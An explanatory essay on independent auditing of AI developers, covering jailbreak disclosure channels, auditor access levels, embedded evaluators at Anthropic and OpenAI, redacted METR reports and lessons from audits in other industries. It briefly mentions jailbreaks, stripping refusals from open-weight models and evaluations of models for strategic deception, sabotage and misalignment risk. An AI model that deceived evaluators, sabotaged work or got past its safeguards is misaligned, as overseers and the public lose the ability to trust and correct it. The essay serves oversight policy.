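None of this works if the people who find flaws have nowhere to report them. Piao and colleagues examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no public channel for reports, and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI flaws in their policies. They usually accepted reports about stolen data or broken access controls, but accepted reports about jailbreaks only 27% of the time.

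The largest developers aren't much better. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, both required researchers to join a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement that could silence them indefinitely. Barton-Cooper once sent SpaceXAI evidence that its model had given step-by-step help with a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

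Google argues that reporting programmes are poorly suited to jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and would benefit from more demand for such testing. Even so, Google's argument is a better reason to allow more time for fixing jailbreaks than to refuse reports of them.

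The usual compromise in software security is coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately and may publish it after the company has had a limited time to fix it. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated such disclosures since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse for AI, which would grade reports independently, alert every affected developer and publish how long each took to respond. Those response times would give a certifier evidence that didn't come from the company. Details that could help someone build a weapon would stay secret even after the fix.

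In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues called more broadly for standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers and a way to share reports among developers. Longpre later worked on FLARE-AI, a tool designed to send one report to everyone who needs it. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes an audit of 12 existing reporting systems and finds that researchers often don't know what to report or where. Reports can go on to CERT/CC, which can arrange disclosure and issue the standard identification numbers used for software flaws, according to Carnegie Mellon University. But in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026), Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre say the tool is still at the demonstration stage and delivers reports to only a few organisations.

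Researchers also take a legal risk, because testing a model's safeguards usually breaks the developer's terms of use. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who search for flaws in good faith and follow stated rules. Piao and colleagues found this promise in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of those that don't. A policy that excludes jailbreaks may not protect someone who reports one, even if it has a safe harbour.

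A developer's promise doesn't bind prosecutors either, so Brundage and colleagues want policymakers as well as developers to create safe harbours. These would protect only researchers and auditors who follow established good practice, and would still leave victims someone to hold liable. Without these conditions, a thief who had taken 50 refunds from Ostrel could claim to have been doing research. A reasonable rule might protect someone who proves the flaw by taking one small refund, returns the money and reports the flaw within a day.

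Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI support bounty and disclosure programmes for safeguards, but warn that a company without the right groundwork might not properly handle the reports it receives, according to Professional Security. An auditor should therefore follow several reports from arrival to repair, not just check that the company has published an e-mail address.

### Models that nobody can recall

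Certifying a developer's response is much less effective for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. UK AISI notes that users can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and switch off any filters around it. The developer can publish a safer version, and honest companies may install it, but an attacker will keep the old one. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on flaw disclosure, adds that retrained copies outside the developer's control now pose the same problem.

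Openness does help auditors in some ways, because anyone can test the model without an account that the developer might cancel, and a customer can keep exactly the version that an auditor examined. If Ostrel builds its agent on an open-weight model, shoppers can't change the copy on Ostrel's servers. Ostrel can patch its filters, update the model and enforce refund limits in its payment software, so an AIUC-1 certificate could mean as much as it would with a rented model.

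People who download the model to misuse it can remove its safeguards, so an auditor who wants to know whether it could help them build a weapon should test it without those safeguards. There is early evidence that leaving certain harmful material out of the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills, but UK AISI says it is unclear how well this works in practice. If it does work, an auditor could check whether those skills are still missing after a skilled team has tried to train them back in.

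Open-weight models also limit what a certificate for a closed model can achieve. Suppose an auditor confirms that Halvern's safeguards make it very difficult to get help with a cyberattack. Those safeguards protect the public mainly until a downloadable model can give the same help. UK AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Software companies can still use this delay to fix the flaws that such models will find.

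For an open-weight model, the most important audit comes before release, because a developer who learns of a dangerous skill after publishing the weights can only warn people. Halvern's model is closed, so if an auditor found the same skill there, Halvern could add a filter or withdraw the model the same day.

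## How much do auditors need to see, and what are they shown?

Suppose Halvern tells its customers, "Our safeguards block weapons advice." An auditor who can only chat with the model could disprove this in an afternoon by getting such advice from it. Confirming the claim is much harder, and how thoroughly the auditor can check it depends on what Halvern is willing to show.

### Four grades of access

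An auditor with query access can send requests and read the answers, as any customer can. Partial access to the model's internals adds things customers don't normally get, such as its raw reasoning or a version with the filters switched off. An auditor with the full weights can retrain the model and study what happens inside it as it answers. Organisational access covers the company's documents, logs and staff.

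| Access | What it can establish about Halvern's claim | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether particular attacks work from an ordinary account | Whether a refusal comes from a filter, from training or from ignorance |
| Partial internals | Which safeguard stopped a request, and whether the model's reasoning mentions a test | Whether the written reasoning is complete, and what the model could do after retraining |
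| Full weights | What the model can do once retraining has removed its refusals | Whether every customer gets the same filters |
| Organisational | Who is exempt from the filters, how often they have failed and how staff responded | Whether the filters would stop an attack nobody has tried |

An auditor who sees only refusals can't tell how much useful information about weapons Halvern's model has. If it has none, a broken filter does little harm, but if it has a lot, public safety depends on the filter.

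Some facts about a company won't come out in any test of its model. Suppose Halvern has switched off its biology filter for 40 pharmaceutical companies, which account for 2% of its traffic, or two million of its 100 million monthly uses. A tester with an ordinary account will never encounter the unfiltered model, no matter how many questions they ask. Anyone with the list of exemptions could discover the unfiltered use in minutes, but the list wouldn't show whether the filter works for everybody else.

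An auditor therefore needs different access for different claims, and more access doesn't always help. To find out whether a shopper can trick Ostrel's refund agent, an auditor needs to attack the agent and read the code that limits its payments. Access to Halvern's model weights would add very little. Weights are most useful for testing a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

### The AI Assurance Levels

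Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Such an auditor might attack Halvern's safeguards but accept the company's word that customers use the same version and that nobody is exempt.

At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and takes a broader view of risks across the company. The auditor might compare the list of exemptions with the server logs and interview the engineers who maintain the filter. At AAL-3, the auditor leaves even fewer assumptions unchecked. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out any material deception by the company.

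The top levels of the scale are so demanding because a dishonest company controls its own records. An auditor can catch a mistake or a careless lie by comparing a list with the logs. To catch a careful lie, the auditor would need proof that the logs are complete and that Halvern isn't running another model on computers it never mentioned. The cryptographic methods for proving which model is running aren't ready for the largest models, and they wouldn't reveal a hidden data centre. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 neither technically nor organisationally feasible yet, and they want AI companies, governments and philanthropists to fund research and early trials.

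For now they recommend AAL-1, the lowest level, for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They call AAL-1 the peak of current practice, which reflects quite badly on the field at the end of 2025. Most outside assessments then relied on public information and products that anyone could use. Developers that gave assessors more access did so under individually negotiated contracts, rarely made the terms public, and could influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, who could gain work or influence if companies adopted the levels. But the paper does little to promote their existing work, since it rates even the best work in the field at AAL-1.

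### How access grew during 2026

Developers have given outsiders early access to models for years. OpenAI has supported independent tests of unfinished models since GPT-4 and lets outside teams apply their own methods. In July 2026, for example, Apollo Research assessed GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage and compared it with pre-release versions, according to Apollo's *Scheming research*.

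METR has had more access to the companies' internal information. When it reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, it received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and information on how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public details could appear in the public report.

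METR designed that exercise to assess whole companies and to be repeated periodically, regardless of when models are released. This is a sensible way to keep pace, because a developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and an audit tied to the release would come too late.

All of this access was voluntary. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to UK AISI for testing. UK AISI later tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, but only because Anthropic agreed. Illinois will give auditors a legal right to see relevant materials starting in 2028.

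### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead it wants evaluators to see that information and publish their evidence and conclusions. The aim is for evaluators to understand Anthropic's systems about as well as Anthropic does.

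Six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which get less access and more limited rights to publish.

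OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that develops tools for examining the inside of models.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access for six people | A scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | The assessors publish independently |
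| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Timing | METR's first results came three weeks after the announcement | OpenAI can ask for a delay |

OpenAI's arrangement brings in more kinds of expertise, and one assessor may catch a problem that another overlooks. But if each assessor sees only its own part of the company, they may all miss a problem that arises from how the parts interact. Suppose one team confirms that Halvern's filter works and another that its staff follow the release policy. Neither would notice that the policy lets sales managers exempt a customer from the filter. A single evaluator with access to the whole company is more likely to notice, but then everyone outside depends on that evaluator's judgement.

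The average large developer released a flagship model about every eight weeks in early 2026, so if OpenAI held back a finding for two months, most customers might have stopped using the model by the time the finding was published. A short delay to fix a dangerous flaw is reasonable, but a fixed limit, such as 30 days, would prevent delays from being used to hide bad news.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), which cites two people familiar with the talks, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared findings could reveal trade secrets.

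### What METR found and what Anthropic removed

On 5 November, METR published its first high-access assessment, which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a company's safety work may not keep up if its models improve faster and faster. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter to British MPs from Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, summarises the result. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic broadly agrees.

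Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its main conclusions, and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

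Anthropic had redacted much less when METR saw less. In a March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) counted five redactions and judged that disclosing the passages would have some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had read only the company's internal risk report, so they had far fewer secrets to reveal.

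The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of openness. Under the new terms, METR learned more but could publish less of it. The public still gained something, because a veto makes published reviews harder to trust even when a company never uses it. If Halvern can veto reviews, readers of a favourable review don't know how many unfavourable ones it has blocked.

Access to the unredacted documents also let METR check what Anthropic had told the public. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and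 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two. But a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3, and an auditor who saw only the public version would have had no grounds to object. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

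### When redaction becomes commercial

Amodei has said that Anthropic may redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions will nonetheless be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Chiodo thinks that if a company's first proposal includes a right to redact, the company has already failed on safety.

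Chiodo goes too far, because some redactions protect the public. A detailed account of how testers got past Halvern's weapons filter would help the next attacker. But companies can apply the label "proprietary" too broadly. One of the five redactions that METR reviewed in March was labelled as intellectual property, although the passage was only commercially sensitive. That case did little harm, and METR could correct the label in public because it had read the passage, which readers of the redacted version could not do.

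The evidence about research speed is a harder case. Details of how Anthropic uses AI to build better models would show how fast risk is growing, but would also show competitors how to go faster. Anthropic's reason for removing them may be sincere, but removing them also protects its business, and no outsider can tell how much each motive counted.

Disclosing that redactions exist lets readers know how much they are taking on trust, but other experts still can't examine the redacted evidence. That is a serious loss here because METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. One honest person could have checked a simple count for everybody, but other researchers might have drawn a different conclusion from evidence this ambiguous.

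Cotra (2026) makes a broader version of this argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. The science of how people might lose control of AI is young and has no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra thinks outside evaluators are valuable but worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Researchers can't develop safety standards if they see only a few experts' judgements and not the evidence behind them. On this view, even a perfectly honest embedded evaluator is only a partial substitute for publishing the evidence.

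### Friends at the next desk

Embedding may also make evaluators reluctant to criticise. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the staff drinks on Friday and then find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends.

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR was too close to Anthropic to begin with. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to recuse itself. SE Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

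METR's published work is the best answer to the concern about capture. In May, before any of its staff were embedded at Anthropic, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February argument about the risks of automated research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. The November reviews weren't flattering either, but the embedded team had been announced only three weeks earlier, too recently for friendships to affect anyone's judgement. Reviews published a year from now will be better evidence of whether METR remains as blunt.

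Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom American bank supervisors station inside large banks. The precedent is useful but not entirely comforting, because in 2009, after the financial crisis, an internal review led by David Beim of Columbia University found that supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had been too deferential to the banks. Examiners also have legal powers that METR lacks. They rarely publish what they find at a particular bank, but they work for an authority that can order the bank to change. METR can't order changes, so its main power is to publish its findings, and redaction weakens that power.

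Rotating evaluators would help prevent capture. If Halvern had six embedded evaluators and their employer replaced two every six months, nobody would stay longer than 18 months, and four people who knew the company would always remain. Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. An evaluator who hopes to work for Halvern next year has a reason to be lenient now. The drawbacks of rotation are that newcomers need time to learn where a company's problems are and that the field has few people to rotate.

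Keeping evaluators away from staff would prevent friendships, but it would also make the audit much worse. Chiodo told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none, because either way they can't get anything done. Auditors mainly need access to people. If Halvern's records show that testing fell from 200 hours to 20, an engineer can explain in five minutes that a manager wanted to launch before a rival did, which may not be written in any document.

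Evaluators with good access to people still need to know what to ask. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. A repeatable test also limits the damage from capture, because a second team can run it and compare the results.

### Theft and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to be careful about what they share. The weights of a leading model are very valuable, and anyone who stole them could remove the safeguards. Thieves could also steal secrets from an evaluator's computers, which are probably less well defended than the developer's.

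Attackers have already targeted METR. In March 2026 they stole a key that gave access to public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May they systematically probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR (2026) believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

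METR also limits what its own employees know. METR (2026) explains that only the researchers who evaluate an unreleased model can see its answers. Everyone else at METR knows the model by a codename such as "playful-panda". METR makes a separate copy of its software for each evaluation, and only the people working on that evaluation can open it. These are sensible precautions against leaks, but they leave fewer colleagues able to spot a mistake.

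The companies also worry about the evaluators themselves. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion included having a company's employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so such a ban could apply only to individual evaluators, not whole organizations. That seems a fair compromise, since people can't forget one company's methods while working at a rival. Observers are a worse idea, because an engineer at Halvern is unlikely to tell an evaluator that a launch was rushed in front of a colleague from the legal department.

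Technical arrangements can reduce the conflict when an auditor needs the weights. Halvern could keep them on its own secure computers, let the auditor run tests there, and check that only the results are taken out. The auditor would then have to make sure that Halvern had loaded the right model and hadn't altered the results.

Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive documents to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. This could let an auditor learn from thousands of internal messages without reading them. But if Halvern's own model wrote the summaries, the auditor would be relying on the system under audit. Checking a random sample of summaries against the originals would help, but at least one auditor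 would need access to those originals.

None of these methods determines who may read the finished report. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a summary or redacted version and giving the full text to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. In an early test of this idea, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's November assessment. White refused on 4 December, but conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

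In a reply the same day, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), accepted that there was a case for keeping commercial secrets from the public, but argued that Anthropic could still show them to MPs in confidence. Byrne is right that Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions, the danger of helping other developers, applies much less to a confidential copy. Anthropic could still worry about leaks, and most MPs would need expert help to interpret the evidence. A second evaluator who read the full report and said publicly whether the redacted version was fair might address both problems. Byrne has asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

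## Do audits tell the truth when the audited company pays?

An auditor who has seen everything may still leave the worst findings out of the report. Halvern will choose and pay the auditor that Illinois requires, just as Ostrel chooses and pays for its certificates, and either company can hire someone else next year if it dislikes the result. Auditors in other industries have worked under this arrangement for decades, so there is some good evidence on how it affects their reports and what can be done about it.

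### When honesty pays

Suppose an auditor discovers that Halvern broke its own safety framework. The auditor can report this or issue a false clean report. If the auditor is honest, Halvern will dismiss it with probability *q*, and it will lose future fees worth *V*. If it lies, someone will find out with probability *p*, and it will lose *L*, which includes fines, damages and the business of other clients. For an auditor who cares only about money, honesty pays if:

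*pL* > *qV*

Suppose the future fees are worth $5 million, an honest report carries a 40% chance of dismissal, and a false one carries a 5% chance of getting caught. An honest report then costs the auditor $2 million on average, and a false report costs more only if *L* exceeds $2 million divided by 0.05, or $40 million. A large accounting firm might lose that much in a scandal. A research group with $10 million in the bank would go bankrupt first, so raising the penalty from $10 million to $40 million wouldn't make it any more careful.

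Most auditors have a conscience, and some become lenient without deciding to lie, for instance after befriending the client's staff. The formula leaves out both of these factors, but it is useful for comparing reforms.

| Reform | Effect in the example | Loss needed for honesty to pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | *q* = 40%, *V* = $5 million, *p* = 5% | $40 million |
| Heavier fines or damages | *L* rises | Still $40 million, but a false report is more likely to cost that much |
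| Developers pay into a common pool but still pick their auditors | None, because a harsh auditor still loses the work | $40 million |
| Halvern must change auditors every few years | *V* falls to $2 million | $16 million |
| Public inspectors recheck audits and expose one false report in five | *p* rises to 20% | $10 million |
| A regulator picks the auditor, and Halvern can't dismiss it | *q* falls to zero | Any loss at all |

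Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, so Halvern can't pay a bonus for a clean report. But the ban doesn't change any term in the formula, because Halvern can still hire a different auditor next year.

### An experiment with polluting factories

The best evidence on these reforms comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator and described it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

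Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the plant and the regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably making up their readings.

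The sample included all 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed these audits. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

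Towards the end, the engineers also visited a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from using more honest firms.

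The plants then polluted less than those under the old system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300.

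The researchers tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors started being paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay mattered, but every auditor in the new system started receiving it at the same time. Two years may also be too short for the engineers and auditors to begin colluding. Gujarat made random assignment, preset fees and rechecks official policy in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a research funder that supported the study.

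### How far the result carries over to AI

The Gujarat result applies best to facts that a second auditor can check. If Halvern's auditor reports 200 hours of expert testing and the timesheets show 140, an inspector who recounts the hours will also get 140. An inspector can likewise recheck a list of customers exempt from a safety filter.

This kind of recheck carries over less well to tests of a model's behaviour. The Gujarat engineers measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same technology as the auditors. By contrast, UK AISI and Anthropic found very different rates of misconduct in the same model because they used different exercises. If an inspector's result differed that much from an auditor's, it would be hard to tell whether the auditor had reported falsely or the two had used different methods. The auditor would have to keep the exact version of the model, the test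 questions and the grading rules so that an inspector could repeat the test.

Paying auditors of AI systems for accuracy would be even riskier. In Gujarat, an auditor who agreed with the engineers was probably right. But an auditor of an AI system who earned more for agreeing with an inspector might leave out a surprising finding that the inspector was unlikely to reproduce.

There are also fewer auditors to assign in AI. In the experiment's first year, 42 firms were auditing the plants, and more volunteered for the new system than it needed. Only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and several already work for the developers. Auditors also need much longer to learn how a company such as Halvern operates than to learn where to measure a factory's waste water. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they first have to get to know a client.

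Truthful reports helped in Gujarat partly because the regulator was willing to act on them. In the year before the study, about 10% of the plants had their electricity or water cut off at least once. By contrast, Halvern might read a truthful report, pay the comparatively small fine in Illinois and carry on.

### What failed audits elsewhere add

The American energy company Enron went bankrupt in 2001 after publishing misleading accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $52 million from Enron the year before, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. The scandal destroyed Andersen, which had about 85,000 staff. The firm's potential loss, *L*, could hardly have been larger, yet it didn't make the audit strict enough. One likely reason is that the partners in charge of the account gained a lot from keeping it, while the whole firm shared the risk. Penalties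 therefore need to reach the people who sign the report.

Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by bond issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake, as the formula predicts for a larger *V*.

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist. For several years its auditor, EY, had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee without checking directly with the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money. Auditors should get important evidence from its source. If Halvern rents computers from a cloud company, its auditor could ask the cloud company how much computing power Halvern used.

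The French manufacturer PIP sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone while holding a European certificate. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, announced its inspections of the company's quality system in advance, so PIP had time to hide the evidence. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. EU law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to medical-device makers at least once every five years.

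The US Federal Aviation Administration lets Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing changed the plane's flight-control software so that it could move part of the tail about four times as far as the original safety analysis had assumed. Key officials didn't know about the change. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An authority that delegates its checks still has to learn of important changes and needs staff who can recognise why they matter.

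### New York's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use some AI hiring tools to pay an independent auditor each year to compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If a tool approves 50% of men and 38% of women, the ratio of the two rates is 0.76. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city's law doesn't set a minimum. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the tool. The Center for Democracy and Technology considers the law too narrow.

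For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers for audit reports and notices, and found 18 reports and 13 notices. The researchers couldn't conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because the law covers a tool only if it largely determines the decision, and each employer judges whether its tool does. Some employers may not have used such a tool at all.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had reason not to publish them. If 40 employers had commissioned honest audits and only the 18 with good results had published them, job applicants would have seen the same 18 reports. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine for failing to comply at $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination case can cost far more, so an employer with a bad result might prefer to risk the fine.

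The city's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller published a review of enforcement in the law's first two years, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the responsible department. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits. The comptroller reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

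If all 17 problems were real, the city had caught about 6% of them, close to the 5% chance of detection in the example above. The comparison is rough because some of the problems may have been the employers' fault rather than the auditors'. The city had its own procedure for these reviews and access to technical experts in another department, but it used neither. It has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including asking for demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

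### Europe's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is a much larger test. Under Article 37, online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company meets its duties under the Act, such as removing illegal content and managing risks to the public. In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of these services as a search engine, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026). The first 19 services published their audits about a year and a half after joining the list, so ChatGPT's first report may not appear until early 2028.

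Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). The auditors were willing to give bad marks. In the first round, every report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In the second, 19 of the 21 platforms that had published reports received a negative overall opinion.

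This seems to count against the idea that paid auditors please their clients. But a negative overall opinion is less damaging when nearly every competitor has one too, so *q* is probably low. A platform can also get a negative overall opinion for failing a single duty. KPMG (2026) found that only 6% of the opinions on individual duties were negative in the second round, down from 11% in the first. KPMG's percentages add up to 100 without a category for duties on which the auditor gave no opinion, so they seem to exclude those duties. The platforms may also have improved, but the figures come from a firm that performs these audits.

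The auditors often gave no conclusion on the most important duties. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists 14 provisions on which EY gave no conclusion for Facebook because the Commission was already investigating them and might have evidence that EY lacked. Holznagel finds no basis for this in the Act and argues that auditors are needed most where regulators suspect a breach. The accounting firms also stated that they gave no opinion on the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms, although under the Act's preamble, auditors should be able to audit them.

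On other duties, the platforms largely set their own standard. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would not interpret the law. The Act requires "timely" decisions on users' complaints, and Facebook defined that as 72 hours. EY can accurately report that Facebook meets this deadline without showing that 72 hours is fast enough. Publishing such definitions is still useful, because outsiders can now challenge them.

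Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared how the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok checked the same rules. One rule forbids platforms from using profiling to target ads at users they are reasonably certain are under 18. Meta and YouTube both passed. Meta's auditors accepted users' stated ages as enough for reasonable certainty, while YouTube's auditors said they had confirmed that the platform identified minors with reasonable accuracy, but gave no figures.

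On another rule, TikTok's auditors said they couldn't get enough evidence that users' choices had properly changed their recommendations throughout the year. TikTok got a negative conclusion, while YouTube passed based on a claim that Solarova and colleagues consider poorly supported. The researchers saw only the public reports, and the confidential versions may contain better evidence. But if reporting a gap in the evidence leads to a worse grade, auditors who want to keep their clients have a reason not to look for gaps.

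X, formerly Twitter, is the closest case to the incentive model. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave an opinion even on duties that the Commission was investigating. Albert found that FTI was the only auditor in the first round to give negative conclusions on how a platform assessed and reduced risks to the public. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law. It then hired BDO, which followed the accounting industry's guidance and gave no conclusion on duties the Commission was investigating.

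The sequence doesn't prove why X changed auditors, and only one other of the first 19 platforms did so. But all the other platforms, and the auditors who want their business, can see that a company may reject a critical audit and hire a different auditor the following year without breaking Article 37.

Scott (2026) reports in *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* that the Commission has started to impose substantial fines, which totalled €870 million by December 2026, including €550 million for the shopping site AliExpress and €120 million for X. These decisions rest on the Commission's own findings, and Albert says that audits add little more than context. The fines therefore show what a regulator with legal powers can do, but they aren't evidence that the audits work.

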